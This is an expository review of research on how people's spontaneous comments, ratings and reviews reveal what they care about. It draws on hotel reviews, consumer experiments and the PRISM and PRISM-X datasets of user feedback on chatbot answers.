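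Hsee and colleagues measured how much knowledge about an exam affects people's judgments of an applicant's score. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential to succeed at university from 0 to 10. Each student saw one of four scores on a foreign entrance exam and received one of three amounts of information about the exam.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 | Effect of 300 extra points |
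|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about typical scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 | 0.71 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 | 2.28 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 | 5.26 |

The researchers told all the students that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better. Even so, 300 extra points raised an applicant's rating more than seven times as much when students knew the range of scores. Students who knew only the average mostly distinguished between applicants above and below it.

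The exam therefore really did have less weight for students who didn't know the range, even if they cared about it just as much. The same problem affects star ratings. If guests can't judge fire safety, it will hardly affect their ratings or come up in their comments. The derived weight and the comments would then agree, but this wouldn't show that guests don't care about fire safety.

*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extends this work into a general account of when people react differently to different levels of something they care about, such as incomes, petrol prices or temperatures. It also covers when people mispredict their own or others' reactions. For example, someone comparing two hotel rooms online may expect an extra three square metres to matter more than it will once they are in the room with nothing to compare it with.

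*When Is More Better?* (2005) says that people become insensitive to amounts when they rely on feeling rather than calculation, when they can't judge an amount by itself, and when they see one option at a time. All three conditions will often apply to a guest writing about a single stay.

### What people may leave out

These experiments measured prices and ratings, not comments, but they suggest that people will tend not to comment on dimensions for which they have no reference point, even if those dimensions matter to them, because they can't judge them. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller in a foreign country who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night but doesn't know what rooms there usually cost. The traveller cares about price and knows what $50 is worth, but can't say whether the room is cheap.

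The mention model has a separate term for ease, which probably understates the problem. Hsee and colleagues assume that people treat a level they can't judge as roughly neutral. This sets the deviation in the model to zero, so the chance of a comment no longer depends on weight. Guests who can't judge fire safety would then be equally likely to say nothing about it, whether they care deeply or not at all.

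The prediction also covers what kinds of attributes people mention. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025), attributes that people can easily judge in isolation are often qualitative, while those that require a comparison are almost always quantities. Reviews should therefore mention qualitative details, such as a broken lamp, more often than quantities, such as floor area in square metres.

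Small faults may also count for too much. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), each person saw only one set of dinnerware. Those who saw 24 intact pieces judged their set more favourably than those who saw the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. Similarly, a hotel might get better reviews by removing a swimming pool with cracked tiles than by leaving it open.

Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, show that ease of judgment can badly mislead inferences about people's values. They asked 201 Americans how much they would give to hypothetical charities that differed in administrative costs and in the number of lives saved per $1,000 donated. Some people saw one charity, while others saw a charity that saved five lives next to one that saved two and spent 5% on administration.

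| Charity | Average gift when seen alone | Average gift when seen with the two-life charity | Average gift to the two-life charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% administration, 5 lives | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% administration, 5 lives | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% administration, 5 lives | $117 | $241 | $161 |
| 5% administration, 2 lives | $316 | – | – |

When people saw only one charity, they gave less as its administrative costs rose, but they did not give significantly more to save five lives than to save two. When people could compare charities, they gave more to the one that saved more lives, even when it spent 90% on administration (though the difference at 90% fell just short of significance). Administrative costs still mattered in the comparison, since gifts to the more effective charity fell from $358 to $241 as its costs rose. An analyst with only the single-charity figures would conclude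 that donors care about administrative costs and not about lives.

Caviola and colleagues also found that administrative costs were easier to judge as a ratio, possibly because a ratio has a built-in reference point. A cleanliness score out of 10 should have the same advantage over a count of bacteria.

Ease of judgment can also affect votes. Hsee and colleagues describe a study by Lowenthal about two congressional candidates. One would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who compared the two voted for the first, but people who rated them separately preferred the second. Someone who had read about only the first candidate would probably talk about the conviction, because it's hard to know whether 5,000 jobs is a lot.

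Side-by-side judgments may not reflect people's real priorities. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says the experiments don't settle whether judging options together or separately is reliable. The blog Conversable Economist (2018) quotes his warning that a comparison can give too much weight to something that doesn't affect people's experience. Most of the students comparing CD players would not have known whether they could hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion. A side-by-side comparison is a good guide to which of two hotels someone will choose on a booking site, but a poorer one to how much they will enjoy staying in either.

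Ease also varies from person to person. Sunstein reports that experienced baseball card traders show a weaker reversal than inexperienced ones. Hsee and colleagues describe a study by Beattie and Baron in which changing an attribute's range affected people's judgments only of unfamiliar things. A frequent traveller may therefore comment on a mattress because they have slept on hundreds, rather than because they care about mattresses more than other guests do. If telling people the usual range of an attribute changes whether they mention it, they probably couldn't judge it well before.

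### Easy features that stand in for important ones

People who can't judge something important may comment on an easier feature that they take as a sign of it. MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2007), in *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*, call an important but complex dimension a *crux attribute* and the easier feature a *sentinel attribute*. In their example, car buyers care about surviving a crash but can't judge how well a car would protect them, so they place great importance on airbags.

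They tested the idea with paper towels, because manufacturers advertise quilted towels as more absorbent. In an online survey, 217 people who had recently bought paper towels made ten choices between equally priced towels. One group saw no information about absorbency, strength or softness. A second group saw average ratings on all three attributes for every towel, and a third saw ratings that varied. The table shows how much each attribute affected people's choices.

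| Attribute | No information on absorbency | Same absorbency for all towels | Absorbency varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Recycled content | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Packaging | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Pattern | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Absorbency | – | – | 0.34 |

These figures show how unevenly the predicted choices divide among an attribute's levels:

importance = sum over levels of (share of choices − 1 / number of levels)²

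The maximum is 0.50 for quilting, which has two levels, and 0.67 for absorbency, which has three, so the figures can be compared along a row but not down a column.

Quilting lost more than half its importance when people knew that all the towels were equally absorbent, and lost more when they could choose absorbency directly. This suggests that they had valued quilting mainly as a sign of absorbency. But recycled content also lost half its importance when people knew the towels were equally absorbent, and MacDonald and colleagues found no evidence that people used it as a sign of absorbency. Some of quilting's drop in importance may therefore have come from giving people more to think about. The researchers did not test whether these differences between groups were statistically significant.

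A guest who complains about a hair in the sink may care little about the hair and a lot about hygiene they can't see. An analyst who treats "hair" as a separate dimension will give it far too much weight. Grouping all such complaints under cleanliness is a better guess, and researchers can test it by telling a random half of guests how the hotel did in its last hygiene inspection. If a hair lowers ratings less among guests who know the hotel did well than among other guests, guests were probably treating the hair as a sign of poor hygiene.

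### When importance makes a dimension easier to judge

A dimension may also be easy to judge because it is important. People who care about coffee drink more kinds of it, learn what good coffee tastes like and think about it more often. Part of this is what psychologists call *accessibility*, or how readily something comes to mind, which they often measure by how quickly people respond.

In *The structure of attitudes*, Van Harreveld, van der Pligt and colleagues (2000) had people rate 15 attributes related to their attitudes towards condom use in one study and smoking in another. Participants then picked the five attributes they considered most important. They judged these five faster than the others, and in the condom study they also retrieved them more easily. In the smoking study they recalled them better, and a word-recognition test a week later indicated that the important attributes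 were still accessible.

Other studies fit this pattern. Krosnick (1989) found that people reported their important political attitudes more quickly than unimportant ones, even when told to give their first reaction. *Attitudes as stable and transparent constructions* (2004) found that people gave their overall attitude faster after seeing an attribute that was important to them than after a less important one.

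These studies don't prove that importance causes the speed, since nobody can randomly assign people to care about something. Accessibility also has other sources. In *Attitude accessibility as a function of emotionality*, Rocklage and Fazio studied more than 10,000 attitudes and found that those based on emotion tended to be more accessible, particularly when they were positive. A hotel guest may remember a charming receptionist first without caring more about reception than about the bed.

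If importance makes dimensions easier to judge, then controlling for ease can remove part of the effect of importance that the analyst is looking for. In this invented example, all deviations are 0.5, and the log-odds of a mention are 2 × weight + ease − 1.

| Dimension | Weight | Ease | Chance of a mention | Log-odds | Log-odds − 1 × ease | Log-odds − 1.3 × ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.38 |
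| Staff | 0.3 | 0.2 | 45% | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.46 |
| Location | 0.2 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.84 |
| Breakfast | 0.1 | 0.0 | 31% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.80 |

Counting mentions puts location above staff because location is easier to judge. Subtracting ease from the log-odds of a mention gives the right order, but only because the true effect of ease in this example is 1, which the analyst doesn't know. Regressing the log-odds on ease gives an estimate of 1.3, because the easier dimensions also tend to have more weight. Subtracting 1.3 × ease then puts location last, below breakfast, although location has twice breakfast's weight. If ease rose exactly in line with weight, the correction would make all four dimensions look equal. Adding the weights to the regression would solve the problem, but the analyst is trying to find those weights.

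A better way to measure the effect of ease of judgment is to vary it at random. A hotel could tell a random half of its guests the usual range of hygiene scores and see how much more often they mention cleanliness than the other half. The other half should read a sentence about hygiene scores that doesn't give the range, because any reference to hygiene might remind guests of it. The hotel's own score should be close to average. Otherwise, the range might reveal that the hotel is unusually dirty, which would give guests a new complaint as well as making cleanliness easier to judge.

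Response times can't simply replace ease in the regression, because a quick judgment may mean that a dimension is easy, important or both. As with gaze, it helps to compare each person's time with other people's times on the same dimension, after adjusting for that person's general speed. Suppose most guests take two seconds to judge the location, but one guest who is usually as fast as the others takes one second. The difference can't be due to location being easy for everyone. That guest may care more about location, or may just know the area.

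### Other reasons for mentioning something

People also tend to mention what is unusual. McGuire and Padawer-Singer (1976) had American sixth-graders describe themselves in their classrooms and worked out how distinctive each child's characteristics were within the class. On most dimensions, children with more distinctive characteristics mentioned them significantly more often. This suggests that a red-haired child would be more likely to mention hair in a class of brown-haired children than in a class of redheads. Hotel guests may likewise write about a glass lift because it is unusual, even if they care little about it.

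Distinctiveness resembles deviation, but it depends on the alternatives rather than on what the person expected. A researcher can test for it by showing people the same hotel among different alternatives. If they mention its glass lift only when the other hotels have ordinary ones, their comments are weak evidence of how much lifts matter to them.

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers normally try to be relevant and to give as much information as the listener needs, but no more. People therefore tend to leave out what the listener already knows. Someone reviewing a hotel called the Seaview has little reason to write that it has a view of the sea, even if that's why they booked it.

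In *The Expression of the Self and Conversational Context*, Altar (1993) found that small changes to an open question such as "Who are you?", or to the situation in which people imagined hearing it, produced very different self-descriptions. Earlier researchers had claimed that at most 10% of what people spontaneously say about themselves is explicitly evaluative, but Altar found that one could nearly reverse that result. Del Prado, Church and colleagues (2007) found that the salience of some aspects of people's self-concept depended on how researchers assessed it.

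Altar's findings suggest another explanation for the sixth-graders' answers. The children may have mentioned unusual traits to help a listener tell one child from another, not because the traits were on their minds. Changing the audience could separate the two explanations. In the hotel example, half the guests could write to a friend who has seen the hotel's website and half to one who knows nothing about it. If only the second group mentions the sea view, the first group probably left it out because the friend already knew about it.

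Recent exposure can bring something to mind without making it matter more. Holland, Verplanken and van Knippenberg, in *From repetition to conviction*, had people express their attitudes either once or repeatedly. They report results consistent with their prediction that repetition would make people more certain of their attitudes but wouldn't make the attitudes more important to them. A guest who has just answered three questions about breakfast may likewise mention breakfast in the comment box. Record fuel prices may have had the same effect on the American drivers surveyed in 2010. Researchers can measure this effect by randomising which questions people see first.

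Finally, people may mention things to look good. In the paper towel study, towels with at least 30% recycled content accounted for more than 97% of predicted choices in every version of the survey. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that some people may have given the answer they thought society approves of. People may also have treated recycled content as a sign of environmental friendliness, which the survey didn't mention. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers did expect the audience to matter, since they told participants that a consumer goods company wanted their opinions and revealed the academic purpose only at the end. Comparing public comments with anonymous ones, and both with actual purchases, would be a more direct test.

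### Separating the confounds from weight

| Confound | How it shows in data | Design that separates it from weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of judgment | People call a dimension important when asked but rarely mention it, and experienced people mention it more | Show options side by side, or tell a random half the usual range |
| Sentinel attributes | A minor feature gets many mentions, but matters less once people know about the crux attribute | Give a random half information about the crux attribute |
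| Importance making judgment easier | People judge the dimensions they call important faster than other people do | Time each judgment and compare it with the usual time for that dimension |
| Distinctiveness | People mention a feature more where it is rare | Show the same option among different alternatives |
| Conversational norms | People leave out what is obvious or already on the page | Change the audience or what it knows |
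| Recent exposure | Mentions rise after a related question, advertisement or news story | Randomise prompts and their order |
| Social desirability | People praise or request things they don't pay for | Compare public comments, anonymous comments and purchases |

*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that judging options side by side, rather than separately, takes people longer and makes their reasoning more quantitative and less emotional. A change in weights could therefore come from a different way of thinking as well as from easier judgment.

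Even when people see options side by side, they may not compare them on every attribute. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* tested colour coding and level overlap (giving the options the same level on some attributes) as ways to make comparisons easier in choice experiments with five attributes. People considered three attributes with either method alone and four with both.

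Supplying a reference point is a simpler change, but it doesn't remove every bias. In two experiments, *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) found that a reference point made people more sensitive to the size of a number, but that positive or negative wording still affected their judgments just as systematically. Guests who know the average hygiene score may still react better to "95% of rooms passed" than to "5% of rooms failed".

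An analyst who has only existing reviews can't run these experiments. Comparing how often different people mention the same dimension is then safer than comparing different dimensions with each other. If one guest mentions cleanliness in most of their reviews and another hardly ever does, the general difficulty of judging cleanliness can't explain the gap. Differences in their experience, the hotels they chose or how much they write could still explain it, so the analyst should compare guests who are similar in these respects.

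## What people comment on in AI responses

People who use a chatbot also rate answers, pick favourites and say what they would change. Unlike hotel reviewers, who stay in one hotel at a time, they can compare several models' answers to the same question. If the answers differ in length, an analyst can see how a person reacts to length without guessing what they wanted or how generously they rate.

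### The PRISM data

The most useful data come from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked them for several kinds of report:

1. Before chatting, people used a slider to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses".
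2. They then held about six conversations, some on any topic, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and people rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect".
3. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite first answer had done on seven attributes.
4. They also rated how important each attribute had been in choosing that answer ("I chose this response because it was well-written"), or picked N/A if the statement was irrelevant.
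5. Finally, they wrote a comment on the whole conversation, saying what was good, bad or missing.

The first step gives stated weights, and an analyst can estimate derived weights from the ratings in the second step. The comments, which averaged 29 words, come closest to voluntary evaluation because people chose which dimensions to mention, although the form asked everyone for a comment.

Kirk and colleagues found that the reasons in step 4 closely followed the performance ratings in step 3, except for safety. Both had little relation to the priorities people had stated at the start.

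### The weight on length

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this gap using the ratings of 29,347 first answers by 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were supposed to match the seven attributes, so they counted cautionary phrases for safety, for instance. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length, lists and refusals. They then fitted a version of the additive model:

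rating = conversation average + sum over features of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation average removes whatever the answers to one prompt share, such as a dull topic or a harsh rater. The model effect accounts for some models being better liked than others. The table shows some of the weights, in points on a 100-point scale per standard deviation of the feature within conversations.

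| Feature of the text | Matching survey attribute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | 1.93 |
| Coherence | fluency | 1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | safety | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, even though Kirk and colleagues had tried to remove its effect by telling the models to use no more than 50 words. Because the median answer had 57 words, the weight describes a preference among short answers, and people who prefer 80 words to 40 may not prefer 800 words to 80.

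It's also unclear whether people valued length itself. They perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so they may have used length as a visible sign of these qualities, which are harder to judge. Longer answers may also have contained more useful information. An experiment could separate these explanations by padding some answers without adding content.

Participants had rated safety at 80 out of 100 for importance, and the near-zero weight on cautionary phrases doesn't show that they were indifferent to it. The number of these phrases was a poor measure of safety, because answers with more of them didn't seem any safer to participants. Participants also gave their favourite answers a higher average score for safety than for any other attribute. If nearly all the answers seemed safe, participants could seldom choose between them on safety, as in Myers and Alpert's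 example of car buyers.

The preference for longer answers also showed up two years later. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants to compare four newer chatbots. With each extra 100 characters in a first answer, the odds that people would choose it rose by 57%. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that people gave higher ratings to chatbots that were more specific, and also to more sycophantic ones, which flattered them or agreed too readily. Few people are likely to say in a survey or a comment that they want flattery.

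### Comparing priorities, reasons and requests

If stated priorities reflect what people reward, someone who gives an attribute more priority than other people do should also give it more weight in their ratings. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight vary with a person's priorities:

person's weight = average weight + γ × stated priority

If γ is zero, the stated priority does not predict the weight. Many people had rated almost everything as important, so the researchers used relative priorities, which compare a person's rating of each attribute with their other ratings. They ran similar tests on the comments. The table shows how many rating points a weight changed for each standard deviation of the report.

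| What people reported | Weight it might predict | Change in weight | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of an attribute | Matching text feature | 0.09 | No |
| Priority of an attribute | How strong other people found the model on that attribute | 0.93 | Yes |
| Requests for shorter answers in other conversations | Length | −0.78 | Yes |
| Requests for shorter answers in earlier conversations | Length | −0.68 | Yes |
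| Request for a shorter answer in the same conversation | Length | −0.10 | No |

The first row averages the results for all seven attributes. Its standard error was 0.08, so even the largest plausible effect is small compared with average weights such as 3.69 for relevance. On its own, this result would suggest that people don't know what they reward, or don't act on what they say.

The second row suggests that the problem lies in the text features instead. Here, factuality was measured by how factual other participants had found the model that wrote the answer. People who placed a higher priority on an attribute rated models more highly when others considered those models strong on it. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average effect fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so a general liking for good models can't explain the result. Their text measure of factuality,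 by contrast, counted numbers and capitalised words, and that count barely tracked how factual people found an answer.

The match was strongest for helpfulness and fluency, and weakest for reflecting the person's values. That makes sense, because people with different values would disagree about which models reflect them, so an average of other people's views is a poor guide. The overall effect of about one point is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation. The measure compares only 21 models, and those that did well on one attribute tended to do well on the others.

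*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each person pick the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and adding the survey answers didn't necessarily help. But the texts were only about 150 words long, so a reader who says a gripping plot is very important had little chance to show it in their choices.

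The reasons people gave for a choice were also only weakly related to the text features. People who said they chose an answer because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual, and this link was far stronger than any link with the text features Chen and colleagues could measure. The reasons were specific, since citing creativity, for example, was linked to perceived creativity and hardly at all to the other attributes. But people gave the two ratings together, on similar sliders with similar wording, which may have produced some of the agreement. As with the British doctors in the earlier research on self-insight, what people sincerely say they noticed may not be what influenced their choice.

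### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants commented on length even though the survey didn't mention it. Chen and colleagues used rules to search the comments for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail", and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer ones. They then scored each person by taking the share of that person's other conversations that included a request for shorter answers and subtracting the share that included a request for longer ones.

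Someone who asked for shorter answers in all of their other conversations would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who never asked. For someone who asked in one of five other conversations, the difference would be about 1.2 points, roughly a fifth of the average weight. The result held when the researchers used only earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given. It also held after adjusting for stated priorities, and people's relative priorities didn't help predict the weight on length.

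This is some of the best evidence that what people choose to mention reflects their weights. But the comparison with stated priorities doesn't show that comments are better than questions, because the survey asked about seven abstract attributes and never about length. A direct question such as "Do you prefer short or long answers?" might have predicted the weight people put on length as well or better, and Chen and colleagues recommend trying such questions.

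Requests did not predict ratings in the same conversation, possibly because people comment on the whole conversation, while the ratings in this analysis cover only the first answers. A person may have liked the longest opening answer and then found the later answers long-winded. People may also comment when answers deviate from what they want. A user who found every answer too short might ask for more detail but have had no long answer to rate highly.

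Chance could also explain the difference. A request for a shorter answer in the same conversation went with a 0.39-point drop in the weight on length, but the margin of error runs from a drop of 1.6 to a rise of 0.8, which includes the 1.2-point drop that one request in five other conversations predicts. A single request may be about equally informative wherever it occurs, and it takes several conversations for the pattern to show.

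The rules used to find requests also missed most of them. An independent coder read 222 comments and agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules had found. But the rules caught only an estimated 22% of requests for shorter answers and 18% of requests for longer ones, because many people asked indirectly, for instance by saying they wanted more examples. Therefore, many people who seemed to say nothing about length had mentioned it. Errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, but Chen and colleagues warn that they can also make it look stronger.

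The researchers planned their test of stated priorities in advance but added the analysis of comments later, so the finding about length needs a new test. People's habits could also explain that finding. Someone who mostly asks complicated questions may both request and reward longer answers, whatever length they would prefer for a simple question. Longer prompts were indeed associated with a higher weight on length.

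The rules also covered mentions of formatting, but these did not clearly predict the weight on lists and headings. Unlike the requests about length, they were counted without regard to whether the person wanted more or less, so "the bullet points were great" and "stop using bullet points" counted the same.

### Predicting one person's choices

If comments reveal weights, they should help predict which answers a person will prefer. Chen and colleagues' starting model, which used the same weights for everyone, ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding what a person had written in other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra pair in 770. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. A better model of people in general, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

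Part of the difficulty is that six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights. When the researchers split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets correlated at about 0.02. Even simulations with stable differences built in gave correlations of at most 0.044, so the low correlation doesn't rule out stable weights.

A different statistical method, which pools evidence from everyone, did detect stable differences between people, especially for length. The estimated average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, both relative to how widely each person spread their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers. But the evidence for these differences depends on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise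 to confirm them for length.

PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, used far more flexible models but also found that training on a person's own ratings adds little over training on everybody's. When people saw one answer from each of four chatbots, they chose the one trained on their own past ratings 31.8% of the time and the one trained on everybody's ratings 28.5% of the time. After full conversations, they rated the personalised chatbot only about 1.5 points higher out of 100.

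When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, but fewer than half edited them when given the chance. Their behavior during conversations was a poorer guide to their preferences. The chatbot they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they explicitly preferred only 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from four.

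### What a "not applicable" answer can mean

PRISM participants could select N/A instead of moving a slider when giving reasons for a choice. The table uses figures from Chen and colleagues to compare how often participants chose N/A for each attribute with how important they had rated it in the survey.

| Attribute | Stated importance (0–100) | N/A, any topic | N/A, values | N/A, controversial topic |
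|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Safety | 80.5 | 11.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.0% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 9.5% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Reflecting the person's values | 54.2 | 21.4% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

In conversations on any topic, the rank correlation between an attribute's stated importance and its share of N/A answers is about −0.86. This is consistent with people skipping what they don't care about, but the attributes also differ in how widely they apply. Any answer can be helpful or well written, while a recipe for lentil soup has little to do with anyone's values.

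The other columns suggest that the topic explains most of the pattern for values. People selected N/A for values 21.4% of the time when they could talk about anything, but only 4.8% when the conversation was supposed to be about their values. Most participants took part in both kinds of conversation, so general indifference to values can't explain the drop.

Like a blank hotel rating, an N/A could also mean that nothing stood out, that the person couldn't judge the attribute, or that they wanted to save effort. It probably doesn't just mean "unimportant", because the slider already had an end marked "Very unimportant".

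PRISM could help separate these readings, since it records a stated priority even for attributes a person later marked N/A. An analyst could check whether people who mark values N/A more often than others in the same kind of conversation had also given values a lower priority. Chen and colleagues treated N/A answers as missing and didn't test this.

### Strategies described after many choices

PRISM has too few ratings per person to check the dimensions someone mentions against the weights implied by their own ratings. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected far more data per person for *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The 132 people who completed all five sessions made about 300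 choices each. In most pairs, the features varied randomly and independently, which makes their weights much easier to estimate than from reviews.

After the last session, these people could describe in their own words how they had decided. They also scored and ranked the features. Keswani and colleagues recorded which features each description named and compared this with each feature's importance in a model of the person's choices. The researchers gave every named feature an equal share, which made some mismatch inevitable. If someone named only life expectancy and waiting time, each counted for half, even if life expectancy had settled nearly every choice.

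People whose decisions were steady over time did not differ significantly from others in how well their descriptions or rankings matched their choices. The steadiest people did tend to have the largest gaps between their scores and their choices, a difference on the edge of significance. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on very few features but still reported several as relevant. Their scores therefore overstated how many features influenced them, much as importance ratings do in consumer surveys.

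These tests compare groups of people. They don't establish how often a named feature mattered or how often an unnamed one didn't, and both rates are needed to judge Peng and colleagues' rule of treating unmentioned features as irrelevant. The rates could be calculated directly from the study's data, but they would probably overstate how well spontaneous comments reveal what matters to people, because participants had read the same eight features hundreds of times and were unlikely to forget one.

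When shown the same pair again, people changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time, and some shifted their weights considerably between sessions. A description written at the end may therefore be accurate about a person's current strategy but a poor fit for their choices from a week earlier.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Comparing comments with weights derived from ratings assumes that the ratings express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many don't. In the PRISM data, they found a person who said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*.

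Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences that people had made up on the spot, depending on what they happened to consider. For example, one person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

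The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are meaningless. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so inconsistent ratings of greetings were bound to count as non-attitudes. The ratings may instead be inconsistent because people rated each greeting relative to the other answers on the screen. Someone might rate a plain "Hi there!" 100 next to three broken replies and 10 next to three charming ones.

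If many ratings are non-attitudes, voluntary comments have an advantage over compulsory ratings. Someone with no view about a greeting must still put the slider somewhere, but doesn't have to write about it. PRISM's comment form loses some of this advantage because it asks everyone what was missing, and people who thought nothing was missing may still try to think of something.

Inconsistent ratings can also bias results, not just add noise. In a second data set, where people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

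Consistency checks can't detect when people use the same word to mean different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three could give perfectly consistent ratings. If they all write "not very helpful", an analyst who counts three mentions of one dimension has combined three different complaints.

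### Filling the gaps with a language model

Some preferences may never appear in comments because people can't put them into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared two ways of predicting which texts people favour, such as which stories get votes or which papers win prizes. One used only criteria that can be checked by a program or described in words, and the other also learned directly from the texts. These criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as coding and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. Language models had searched large numbers of examples for the criteria, so a reader's quick comment would presumably capture less.

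*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) suggests that a language model asked to fill the gaps by guessing what a user cares about would list too many things. In the study, three people and five language models were given a prompt and facts about the user who might have sent it, such as being a Java developer, and decided which facts should affect the answer. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the language models marked 40 to 60%.

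The models agreed with one another more than the people did. Average agreement was 0.60 among models, 0.43 among people, and 0.30 between models and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among several language models is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is right. Most people in the group rejected more than 60% of the facts a model marked as relevant. One model considered a user's creativity relevant to a simple factual question because the answer could mention creative processes.

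Training a small model on people's judgments raised the share of its selections accepted by most people from 27% to 61%, so the problem is at least partly fixable. The three people were also judging on behalf of other users, and a real Java developer might want the answer to reflect their job more or less often than a stranger would guess.

Language models can also infer too much from what users did say. Zhang and colleagues had a model list lasting facts about users from their past conversations and asked people to check them. In just over half of the cases that people were unsure about, the model had generalised from too little evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". Recording a lasting preference for brevity after one request for a shorter answer would be the same kind of mistake.

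## Estimating weights and checking them

Suppose a hotel chain wants to estimate from reviews how much weight its guests give to cleanliness, location and staff. It should:

1. Decide whose weights it wants, for which hotels, and over what range of each dimension.
2. Record what could have prompted or discouraged each mention, including the wording of the review form.
3. Measure how far each stay deviated from what guests expected and, separately, how easy each dimension was to judge.
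4. Estimate how quickly the chance of a mention rises with deviation.
5. Combine the data from many guests.
6. Test the weights on choices that it did not use to estimate them.

Someone auditing an existing estimate can ask how the analyst handled each step.

### Setting up the data

If the chain plans to compare its estimates with stated weights, the survey question has to give the range too. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that weights from direct questions about importance did not grow with the range as they should. In the mention model, the range also sets the unit of deviation. If a deviation of 1 means half the range for cleanliness, it must also mean half the range for location, or the weights won't be comparable.

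Review forms increasingly suggest what to write about. In April 2023, Yelp added reminders of food, service and ambiance to its restaurant review form, with a tick for each topic the writer covered. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) compared about 1.56 million reviews from 2022 and 2023 in seven American cities and found that the reminders shifted reviews towards service and ambiance. An analyst who counted mentions without knowing about the new form might conclude that diners had started to care more about ambiance.

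Prompts can also inflate the counts of topics that were already popular. Yotpo, a software company, says in *Adding Smart Prompts to Your Review Requests* that its forms suggest three topics to each shopper, chosen partly by how often earlier reviewers mentioned them and partly at random. A topic that was popular last year will therefore get more mentions this year, even if shoppers care no more about it than before. The analyst needs a log of which prompts each reviewer saw.

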